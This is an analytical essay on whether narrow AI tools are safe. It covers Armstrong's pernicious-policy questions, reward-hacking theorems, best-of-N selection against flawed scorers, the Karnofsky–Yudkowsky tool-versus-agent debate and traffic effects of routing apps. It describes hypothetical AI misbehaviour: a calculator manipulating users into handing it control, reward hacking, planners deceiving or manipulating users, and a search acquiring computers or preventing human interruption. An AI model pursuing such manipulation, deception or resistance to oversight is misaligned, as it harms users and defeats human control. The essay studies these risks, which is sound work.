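# Are Narrow AI Tools Safe Because They Cannot Find or Test Harmful Plans?

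## The argument and the four questions it depends on

A narrow AI tool is a program that does one kind of job, such as arithmetic, route planning or chess. Some AI safety researchers argue that such tools are safe because they cannot come up with a harmful plan, work out that it would score well, or carry it out. This is an inability argument, a case for safety based on the system being unable to cause the harm in question.

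The pocket calculator is the standard example of a safe narrow tool. Nobody fears one, for fairly plain reasons. It runs a fixed procedure on the keys a person presses, then displays a number. It does not compare ways of responding, holds no information about the person using it, and gets no feedback on what its answer led to. A route planner shares some of these features but compares many routes before it displays one. The calculator's good record is therefore evidence about other tools only if they share whatever makes the calculator safe.

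Stuart Armstrong, a researcher associated with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the sharpest version of this argument in a short post, *AI: requirements for pernicious policies*. Following it requires five terms. A policy is a rule or plan that determines what a system outputs or does in each situation. An objective function is the score that designers build or train a system to maximize. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say the leading companies are trying to build agents that plan, act and pursue goals across almost everything people do. Tool AI, the alternative that Holden Karnofsky discussed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), computes and displays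 answers for people to use and does not pursue goals by acting in the world.

### Solvers, advisors and actors

Armstrong starts from a finer division, which he credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. Solvers, such as calculators, solve a given problem. Advisors, such as GPS route planners, recommend actions to people. Actors act by themselves. Solvers and advisors both count as tools.

Drexler drew these lines because early thinkers had modeled advanced AI on actors like ourselves. They did not know what it would look like, he recalled in his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, so they abstracted from the intelligent systems they knew. An earlier technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), contrasts an agent that gains broad knowledge of the world and makes plans of global scope with a tool that explores solutions to a given problem, uses the computing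 resources it is given, and finishes by delivering an answer.

Armstrong doubts that this division separates safe systems from dangerous ones. He writes that it is hard to imagine a calculator going berserk, whatever its algorithm, but not hard to think of clear examples of dangerous tools. Drexler had already conceded something similar when he noted that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means. Armstrong therefore asks how likely a system's algorithm is to implement a pernicious policy, instead of asking which kind of system it is. A pernicious policy scores high on the objective but is not at all what anyone intended, and its effects may be harmless, even funny, or severe. The answer depends on four questions: whether pernicious policies exist, whether the system can find them, whether it can test them, and whether it would implement them.

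### Do pernicious policies exist?

Armstrong answers that pernicious policies trivially exist. Even a calculator could in theory display a series of messages that manipulate people into giving it control of the world, then finish its calculation without interference. Systems differ in how many such policies they have and how accessible those policies are. An actor that controls a nuclear arsenal has many. An advisor has far fewer, and most of those depend on persuading someone. A solver typically has fewer still. On this account, much of physical containment consists of reducing the number of pernicious policies that could succeed.

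Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the "yes" a mathematical form. They compare a proxy, the score that the designer wrote down, with the true reward, the score that the designer wanted. The pair is hackable if some policy $\pi$ scores higher than another policy $\pi'$ on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2) on the proxy. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so a proxy can leave something out without being hackable, although in this example omitting a second room is enough to make it hackable.

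Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all policies, including those that mix actions at random in any proportion, a proxy that distinguishes between any policies is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. They also prove that when the system chooses from a finite list of policies, some such proxies are unhackable without matching the true reward's ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition missing from the finite-list theorem, which rules out a degenerate case but doesn't change the conclusion.

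The calculator is the extreme example of the finite case. Its designer has fixed a single policy, so there are no two policies whose ranking could be reversed. Armstrong's world-conquering messages exist only in the much larger set of everything a display could show. A hackable pair of reward functions is also a much weaker condition than a pernicious policy, because a reversal counts even when the difference is tiny or when no training process would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimisation, and limiting the optimisation directly affects what a system can find.

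### Can the system find them?

In Armstrong's view, whether a system can find something dangerous depends on the power of its algorithm, not on whether it is a solver or an actor. A basic calculator will never find anything dangerous because its programming is "simple and tight", but a system with the same objective may do so if it has vast resources and can search through policies without restriction.

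A simple model shows how quickly. Suppose that one policy in a million is pernicious and that a system draws policies at random. The chance that it meets at least one in $n$ draws is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n.$$

This comes to about 0.1% for a thousand draws, 63% for a million, and 99.995% for ten million. The increase comes only from running the same type of system, for the same purpose, for longer or on a faster machine.

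The same calculation applies to chatbots. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if a chatbot gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is again 63%.) They also gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with safety training. When they drew one answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% produced at least one. For this reason, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information over billions of requests.

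One in a million is an invented figure, however, and the result depends heavily on it. Take the calculator's persuasive messages. There are about $10^{143}$ possible texts of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Even if $10^{50}$ of them were persuasive, which is a generous assumption, a machine that drew $10^{18}$ texts a second at random for the present age of the universe would have practically no chance of finding one. Blind search finds only what is fairly common. A search that moves step by step towards higher scores does not draw evenly from the whole space, and it will move towards pernicious policies if they score high.

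### Can it test them?

A chatbot gives someone every answer it samples, including the bad ones. A planner that samples a million policies carries out only one, which is why Armstrong calls testing the big question. He argues that a system that has found a harmful policy will never implement it unless it can tell that the policy ranks high on its objective.

The random-search figures support his claim. If a system draws a million policies at random and picks one of them blindly, its chance of picking a pernicious policy is one in a million, the same as if it had drawn only one. If it instead scores the same million policies correctly and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance rises to 63%, provided that pernicious policies outscore all the rest.

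Real scores usually fall somewhere in between, informative but noisy. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study systems that generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that right answers score better on average but that the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few candidates the averages decide, and a right answer tends to win. With many candidates the extremes decide, and the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. For bell-shaped distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ (for correct and wrong), the best score in each group grows roughly as $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and wrong answers catch up near the number $n^\star$ for which

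$$\ln n^\star=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If right answers' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, then among a hundred candidates the best right answer scores about 5.0 and the best wrong answer about 4.6. The two scores are equal at about 3,000 candidates. At a hundred thousand, the best wrong answer scores 7.2 and the best right answer 6.8.

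That formula leaves out how rare each kind of answer is. If only one candidate in a million is of the wrong kind, the same rough reasoning moves the crossover to around $6\times10^{17}$ candidates. Rarity therefore protects strongly against policies that score well through chance measurement error. It protects much less against policies that really earn a high score, which are the kind Armstrong has in mind, because once the system has found such a policy, its high score doesn't depend on chance.

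A comment under Armstrong's post defines testing as establishing that a policy ranks high on the objective, and adds that an algorithm must be able to do this somehow, or there would be no point in having an objective. That seems right, so the question to ask about a tool is whether its score depends only on the answer it displays or also on what that answer does to people. A calculator's score, so far as it has one, depends only on whether the digits are correct, so messages that manipulate the user would not raise it.

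Armstrong describes two ways in which a score could favor policies that also work outside the virtual world. One is a very complicated objective function that encodes many facts about the real world. The system need not have goals about the real world. It can try policies in the virtual version and pick those that score highest, and if that version is a good approximation, those policies may also succeed in the real world. Armstrong thinks such detailed objectives are unlikely, but engineers have since put the detail in a learned model of the environment instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists a growing family of methods, including Dreamer and MuZero, that train policies entirely inside such a model, so the objective can stay simple.

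A poor virtual world is probably a safeguard against elaborate schemes to manipulate particular people, since a scheme worked out inside it would fail in reality. But poor models also cause problems. The same paper proves that, given a full range of policies, any model that does not rank them exactly as reality does must reverse the order of at least one pair outright. How bad the reversals can get depends on how far ahead the system plans. Let the reward for each step be between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in predicting one step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate. No reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ while the planning horizon stays below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ steps. With an error of 1% and a tolerance of one step's full reward, that allows ten steps. At a hundred steps the guarantee is useless, because the designer would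 have to tolerate a reversal as large as the most reward a policy could receive. These are worst cases, and the usual damage may be much smaller.

An experiment with a simulated robot gives some idea of the usual damage. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a fixed policy propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the program ran the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers then added errors only to the predictions. In one analysis, the program discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. It still made unsafe choices, and their number rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool holds more actions that look safe and score well but break a rule.

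The effect was milder across all 60 tasks. Going from one candidate to 75 lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, so searching against a faulty test was slightly better on average than not searching. A perfect simulator would have lowered the share to 4.5%. Some tasks went badly despite the average improvement. In a banana-placing task, which the researchers picked because it shows the effect, violations rose from 40% of runs with five candidates to 80% with fifty.

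In Armstrong's other route, the system tests its behavior in the real world, so it needs no virtual one. Suppose a system translates texts and people repeatedly reward it for accuracy. Depending on what it knows and who gives the rewards, it could end up manipulating those people. Its objective is as simple as before, but once it interacts with people, "all the complexity of humanity" could show up in the reward. This worry applies to reinforcement learning in particular. Armstrong says that resetting the system from time to time and using more objective criteria for the reward would both reduce the danger.

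He adds that human developers could take over the role of testing without meaning to, as they select and refine designs. He expects this only where they consider many designs and use their own judgement to keep the best.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reproduced the mechanism with an automatic selector in place of the developer. In the paper's simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is normally zero. But the task was set up so that predicting above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict on the next round, which reduces accuracy now and improves it later. Ordinary learners almost never adopted this strategy. Large populations often did when an outer program trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of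 the best fifth. The learners had no means of working out that the strategy improved later scores, and the outer program had no information about the strategy and selected learners only by their scores.

In a toy news recommender, the same kind of selection raised accuracy and also changed users' interests faster and further, apparently because users with narrower tastes are easier to predict. The researchers built the possibility of such change into the toy world, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is among real recommenders. It does show that we can infer little about what a whole development process can test from a limit on what one system can test.

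### Would it implement them?

"Friendly AI" is an older name for AI that reliably serves human interests. Armstrong thinks it is more accurate to describe the aim of research on it as having very few pernicious policies in the first place, because they all score low, than as building systems that decline to carry them out. A system that always chooses the top-scoring policy will implement a pernicious one if it ranks first. Other designs might not. A satisficer, for instance, accepts any policy that scores well enough, so it may choose a different one.

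*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a related design, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of a range of ordinary policies. If pernicious policies are rare enough, a random pick is very likely safe. In the one-in-a-million example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of all policies gets a pernicious one only once in ten thousand times, even if every pernicious policy is in that top 1%. The system that takes the best of a million draws can get one up to 63% of the time.

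The robot experiment offers modest support. When Khattar and colleagues let the program spread its choice over several high-scoring candidates, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs under one type of simulator error. Spreading the choice too evenly lost most of the benefit of searching, and the method helped only a little under another type of error.

### Why the combination matters

Armstrong concludes that a calculator is "almost certainly safe" because of a combination of properties: it is a solver, its objective is very simple, its algorithm has no holes, and it can neither find nor test any pernicious policy. For any other design, being just a solver or having a simple objective would not be enough to establish safety.

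A pernicious policy can do harm only if it exists, the system can find it, it passes the system's test, and the system chooses it. A firm "no" to any one of the four questions should therefore be enough to rule out that harm. I think Armstrong insists on several because the usual reassurances do not justify a firm "no".

A solver may search very widely. A simple objective has complex effects once people assign the reward. Developers may unknowingly test a policy that the system cannot test itself. Limits on search, objectives and testing are therefore only partial barriers, and each needs other safeguards alongside it.

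Drexler asked in 2015 which control measures are weak separately but powerful in combination, and which share failure modes. Both questions matter because the strength of a combination depends on whether its parts fail independently. If four barriers each fail one time in a hundred, independently, all four fail together one time in a hundred million. If the failures all come from a single change, such as a much better simulator, all four fail together one time in a hundred.

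Armstrong also warns that "not certainly safe" does not mean "likely dangerous". If a system lacks one of the calculator's limits, one particular argument for its safety fails, but we still don't know how often it would do harm or how severe that harm would be. Skalse and colleagues add a similar caution to their theorem: although an unhackable proxy guarantees that no hacking will occur, a hackable one is far from guaranteeing that it will.

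### Harms outside the argument

All four questions concern only harm that comes from the tool's own optimisation. They do not cover misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses the tool to cause it. A calculator that passes all four still gives a poisoner the same correct dose that it gives a nurse. A comment under Armstrong's post raises a related worry, that tools are very dangerous because they let people apply knowledge they have not digested.

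The remaining source of harm is plain error or interaction with other systems. A calculator that divides incorrectly gives the nurse a wrong dose, though the mistake doesn't come from a high-scoring policy. Armstrong explicitly sets aside badly programmed algorithms. Two trading programs that each sell when the price falls can drive it down together, even if both work as designed. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorts risks by whose actions lead to them, so it separates deliberate misuse from the unanticipated interaction of many systems. According to *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Drexler expects ordinary bugs that testing fails to catch, but is more concerned about misuse by people.

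The nine kinds of system examined below range from route planners to a proposed general predictor without goals. Each challenges a different limit on search, testing, the power to act or the people around the tool. The report deliberately uses hard cases rather than a random sample, so the number that pass or fail does not measure how safe narrow tools are in general.

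## Route planners and the dispute over tools and agents

Route planners became the standard example of a safe tool in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps to argue that even a very powerful AI could be safe if it only showed people its results. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, wrote a long reply, and others have added objections since. Some of the objections apply to today's phone route planners, but others apply only to systems far more powerful than any map program.

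### How a route planner works

A route planner stores the road network as a graph. Each junction is a point, each stretch of road is a line between two points, and each line has a weight, usually the expected time to drive along it. The quickest route is the chain of lines from start to destination with the smallest total weight.

Checking every possible route would take far too long. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky says that a designer would probably start with a standard technique, A* search. For each junction it reaches, the program adds the driving time so far to an optimistic estimate of the time remaining, such as the time needed to cover the straight-line distance at top speed. It always continues from the junction with the lowest total.

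Suppose a driver can leave home for junction A, four minutes away, or junction B, six minutes away. The optimistic estimates for the rest of the trip are eight minutes from A and four from B. The totals are 12 and 10 minutes, so the route planner continues from B and finds that the last road takes five minutes, for a complete route of 11 minutes. It can stop without exploring the roads beyond A, because even the optimistic estimate for that route is 12 minutes.

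If this is too slow on a large map, a designer can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate of the remaining time by a factor such as 1.2. The program may then miss the quickest route, but the route it finds will take at most 1.2 times as long, so no more than 48 minutes if the quickest takes 40. The planner then draws the route on a map and shows the expected time.

A route planner searches only paths on the map and scores each one by adding up its driving times. A message that frightens the driver is not among the options and could not improve a path's score. More computing power doesn't change this, because the search can find nothing better than the quickest path. On Armstrong's four questions, then, a route planner does almost as well as a calculator, even though, unlike a calculator, it searches.

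### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky chose Google Maps as his example because it was already far better than he was at planning routes, but nobody had reason to fear it. In the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one in a form that is easy to understand. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. He argues that the program has no reason to trick anyone because doing so would not raise any score it uses.

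He contrasts tools with agents by describing two short programs. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. The agent instead carries out A.

A* does minimize driving time, but Karnofsky's statement that Google Maps does not maximize anything is about the program as a whole. The first step finds the largest value in a calculation, but the two steps, separately or together, are not an instruction to make P large in the world. He therefore expects a tool to make mistakes, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong option first, but not to deceive.

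He wanted to extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wrote that almost all existing software could run as a tool, including Google Search and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which could list its top answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring options before acting on any of them. If programmers can separate these steps from the acting, they can leave out the instruction to act. He allowed for exceptions, such as a copy of a human brain that nobody knows how to take apart.

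Some people objected that a tool needs data and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can treat its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report that, explain why, and let people decide whether to collect it.

This argument is convincing for a route planner. It extends to AGI only if the first step stays harmless as it becomes more powerful and the second step remains a simple display.

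### Plans that people cannot check

Yudkowsky attacked the second assumption in particular. In a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched a general "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky replied that every line would require solving a large unsolved problem. The system would have to understand the user's wishes, model the world, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan to a human.

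He uses Rubik's Cube to show how hard it is to find good plans. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of turns will do, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Unlike a program that runs A* on a road map, a planner that improved on human answers to problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code.

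Explaining the plan may be harder still. Suppose a planner reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The user asks why, but no person can confirm from the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user is accepting the planner's claims without being able to verify them.

The natural remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but this makes a plan's score depend on the user's reaction. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and close, predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide, and counts the disease as gone at no cost. A designer could instead score how good the outcome is, but then a useful lie might score higher than the truth. If the designer scores the user's happiness, the highest-scoring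 plan might be to talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky argues that someone still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a precise objective, though he does not say that any particular failure is certain.

The part of this reply about modeling the user applies to a planner general enough to predict how people will respond to its advice, since such a system could test policies that work by influencing what people do. It does not apply to existing route planners, because the sum of driving times they calculate does not include the driver's reaction.

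The point about checking does apply to existing planners, in a weaker form. A driver can see whether a route uses real roads and ends in the right place, but can't confirm that it is the quickest without live times for all the alternatives. Many drivers don't check even what they could. Hans Larsen, the public works director of Fremont, California, complained in KSL's *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving* that people are "becoming trained to just blindly follow their mapping apps". A person can therefore miss a bad route even when nothing about it is hard to understand, though a bad route usually does little damage.

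### Powerful search behind any display

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued against the first assumption in his discussion of tools in *Superintelligence* (2014). Like Armstrong, he puts more weight on how powerful a system's search is than on whether the system displays the result or acts on it.

Bostrom sees two ways a software search could cause harm. First, a strong search may return what Armstrong calls a pernicious policy, and people may carry it out because they don't notice what is wrong. Bostrom's evidence includes electronic circuits that an evolutionary search designed in ways that surprised the engineers. Second, the search process itself could cause harm. Software that manages its own search has to decide where to look and how to use its computing resources. If it is capable enough, its plan for the search could include acquiring more computers or preventing people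 from interrupting it. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Bostrom's remark that such "creative" plans appear when the software's abilities "reach a sufficiently high level".

This contradicts Karnofsky more directly than anything in Yudkowsky's reply. Karnofsky's tool and agent have the same first step, so if the danger is in that step, removing the instruction to act leaves much of the danger in place.

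None of this applies to A*, however. Its designer has fixed the rule for choosing what to examine next, and that rule is one line of addition. A* searches only paths on a road map, and none of them is a plan for obtaining computers, however long the program runs. Bostrom's argument concerns systems that can consider plans about people, money and machines. It establishes that limiting such systems to displaying their plans does not guarantee safety, but it does not establish that harm is likely.

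### Why people let tools act

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes a different objection. Even if tools are safer, people will prefer agents, so a world that relies on tools will not last. The economic half of the argument is that people want directions only to reach a destination, and they would rather get there without having to drive.

Speed also gives owners a reason to remove people from decisions. Suppose a program takes one second to reach a decision and a person takes one second to approve it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.1, and no further improvement in the program can bring it below 1. Removing the person at that point would make the whole process 11 times faster. The faster the program becomes, the greater the proportional gain from removing the person. As Gwern points out, human approval is hardly practical for a firm that trades shares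 in fractions of a second.

Yudkowsky had already noticed how much software acts without user approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. People notice only the small part of software that interacts with them, which may explain Karnofsky's impression that most software makes suggestions.

A driverless car can use the same graph and the same search as a route planner, but it drives the route instead of displaying it, which makes it an agent in Karnofsky's sense. The search considers no new candidate routes, but there is no longer a driver who might catch mistakes. If a flood has closed a road that is still on the map, a driver following a phone can stop at the barrier, whereas the driverless car needs sensors and software that recognize the barrier. The car also has to make decisions that a route planner never faces, such as when to brake for a pedestrian,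 and a wrong decision can kill somebody immediately.

Being able to act therefore makes the car a good deal more dangerous, but nearly all of the added danger comes from ordinary errors, and very little is the kind that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. Sorting systems only into tools and agents would class the car as risky and a brilliant, persuasive general advisor as safe. That seems backwards for harm that comes from a system's own optimisation.

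Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking. A system gets better answers with less computation if it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, which examples to learn from and how long to work on a question. He offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and then does as well as the tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

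Some of these choices are riskier than others. A* chooses which junction to examine next, which is harmless because it affects nothing outside the calculation. But choosing which data to collect can affect people, as when a navigation service sends a few drivers down a quiet road to find out how fast it is. Karnofsky's rule that the data stay fixed would prevent this, though the service would then know less about the road. Gwern has shown that the rule has disadvantages, which is a good reason to expect some developers to break it, but not a reason to think that a tool that follows it is dangerous.

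The economic argument looks stronger now than it once did. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later forum discussion, includes the verdict that both camps were "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected and was still "extremely non-agentic". The second reason is now out of date. Developers released AI agents at a fast-growing rate in 2025 and 2026, and people now let them operate web browsers and whole computers.

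### Harm without a search for harm

A comment under the repost of Karnofsky's objection points out an ambiguity in his sketch. The program has to predict the outcome of each action, which could mean the outcome if a person takes the action or the outcome if the program recommends it. The two are the same for one driver on an empty road, but they differ when a service gives the same advice to thousands of drivers. An ordinary route planner can then do harm even though every route it recommends is correct.

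The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920, and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden works through a version with numbers. Two roads connect a suburb to a train station. The wide road is long and always takes one hour. The narrow road is short but clogs up, so if a share $x$ of the drivers use it, it takes $x$ hours. The average time in hours is

$$T(x)=x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1=1-x+x^2.$$

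The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so each driver does at least as well on it as on the wide one. If all drivers choose their own fastest route, $x=1$ and the average is 60 minutes. The average is lowest, at 45 minutes, when $x=\tfrac12$. Half the drivers then still take 60 minutes and the other half take 30, so nobody is worse off.

The app's effect on traffic depends on how many drivers use it. Suppose that drivers without the app know only the wide road, while the app sends all its users down the narrow one. The average trip takes 60 minutes when nobody has the app, about 49 when a quarter of drivers have it, and 45 when half do. The average then rises to about 49 minutes at three quarters and 60 when everyone has the app. At every level of use, the app gives each user correct advice, because the narrow road is never slower than the wide one.

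Adding a road can even make every driver's trip longer, a result known as Braess's paradox. In Roughgarden's example, drivers divide evenly between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using it, so every trip takes 90 minutes. A new link that takes no time then joins the midpoints of the two routes, which lets drivers take both narrow roads. This is never slower for an individual driver, so everyone does it. Each narrow road then takes an hour, and every trip takes two hours.

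These are textbook networks, and Roughgarden warns that the model assumes traffic has settled down. If Pigou's example had two narrow roads and a computer sent everyone to the emptier one, all the traffic would move to one road, then to the other, and back again. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) show mathematically that app users can cause lasting swings of this kind between highways, and illustrate the result with simulations and highway sensor data. Their remedy is to limit how quickly drivers respond to congestion.

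### What the traffic studies measured

The idea that better information might worsen traffic is older than mapping apps. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), the transport researcher Hani Mahmassani questioned in 1991 whether information would automatically improve traffic. Most early research still found large benefits for informed drivers when few drivers were informed.

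Most of the evidence on whole cities still comes from simulations. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) describes one by Google for Salt Lake City, which compares the routes people had taken with the routes Google Maps would have given them. The recommended routes cut travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. Those figures cover only the vehicles that the researchers rerouted, so they do not measure the effect on everyone else.

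The gains and losses are distributed differently in a model of Los Angeles. Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, assumed two groups of drivers, one of which knew little about small local roads. Wider use of apps lowered average travel time and the total distance driven. But according to a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), traffic on low-capacity roads could increase threefold, while traffic on high-capacity roads fell by only 10%. On these figures, the city gains overall, but the people who live along the shortcuts are worse off, whether or not they use an app.

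The most detailed simulation is by Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. They took trips from vehicle GPS data for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome and obtained routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services. They then raised the share of vehicles following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other vehicles took roughly the fastest route, with some random error to imitate human drivers. They ran each setting ten times, changing which vehicles were in each group.

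As more vehicles followed a service, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome. Emissions in heavy traffic fell at first, much as in the extended Pigou example. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still reduced emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. In Florence, the benefit was largest at 70% to 80% adoption and then shrank. In Rome, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions above the level with no navigation, by 0.5% for TomTom's fastest-route service and by 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services in Rome sent traffic onto major roads that were already full. TomTom's eco-routing service showed a similar pattern, so taking fuel consumption into account on each trip did not solve the problem of the trips' combined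 effect.

In the simulation, the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic and could not react to jams caused by the simulated cars. Live data would probably spread some of those cars out, but it could also produce the swings that Bianchin and Pasqualetti describe.

Field studies are scarcer and measure somewhat different things. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses data on trips to school by students in Singapore, who were given sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. It estimates the "price of anarchy", the average travel time when people choose for themselves divided by the best achievable average. The estimate is between 1.11 and 1.22, compared with 60/45, or 1.33, in Pigou's example. In theory the ratio could reach 2.15 if travel time rises with the fourth power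 of traffic, which some researchers consider realistic for roads.

The same team's *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) reports that about 94% of students who used the same type of transport every day kept to the same route. The median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest student from the same neighborhood going to the same school, on trips that averaged around 29 minutes. This is evidence that real traffic can be steadier and more efficient than the worst cases in theory. It is weak evidence about apps, because the study did not look at who used one, and most of the students took public transport.

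Google has since run an experiment on real drivers, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Engineers picked about 100 congested road segments in each of ten American cities. For six months they alternated Google Maps between its normal algorithm and one that steered trips away from those segments when another route took about the same time. The change affected fewer than 2% of the trips they observed. Speeds rose by around 2% on the chosen segments. Across all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars, speeds rose by 0.35%, which saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip.

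This shows that giving each driver the best individual route still leaves some room to improve traffic overall, as Pigou's example predicts. The measured gain was small, but the intervention was also small. None of these field studies compares a city with navigation apps to the same city without them, so the claim that apps make a whole city worse off still depends on models. There is more direct evidence for the complaint that apps send traffic through particular neighborhoods. Fremont banned turns at several intersections at certain times, which made the shortcuts slower than the main roads, so they were no longer the fastest routes for the apps to recommend.

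The harm comes from the combined effect of many correct answers, even though no planner looks for a way to cause a jam. This kind of harm belongs under interaction with other systems, and limiting a planner's search would not prevent it. The direct solution is to score each route by its effect on everyone. Google's experiment did this crudely by counting certain roads as slower than they are. A more ambitious planner would have to predict how many drivers will follow its advice and what the rest will do. That means modeling people's reactions to its own output, which is the ability that worried Yudkowsky. A planner that predicts only how many people will turn left is still a long way from manipulating anyone, but giving planners this ability in order to reduce jams does remove part of the protection against manipulation.

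### The tool position in 2026

The best-known defenders of tools today now base their case on more than a tool displaying its output. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argue against building systems that combine autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (skill at a task). In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of all three and proposes that developers build powerful tools that lack at least one.

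The consensus on research priorities from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 uses the same scheme. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and Tegmark sat on the steering committee. Their examples include a robotic lawn mower, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and a future driverless car that outperforms every human driver. They judge that even this car would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could do only one kind of thing. The table adds three other systems from the dispute.

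| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Route planner on a phone | Low | Low | High |
| Advanced driverless car | High | Low | High |
| Karnofsky's AGI in tool form | Low | High | High |
| AGI that acts by itself | High | High | High |

The scheme handles the driverless car better than the division into tools and agents does. It is less reassuring about Karnofsky's AGI, which lacks only autonomy, so Bostrom's and Gwern's objections both still apply. They apply much less to a system that lacks generality, because it cannot consider plans about people and computers.

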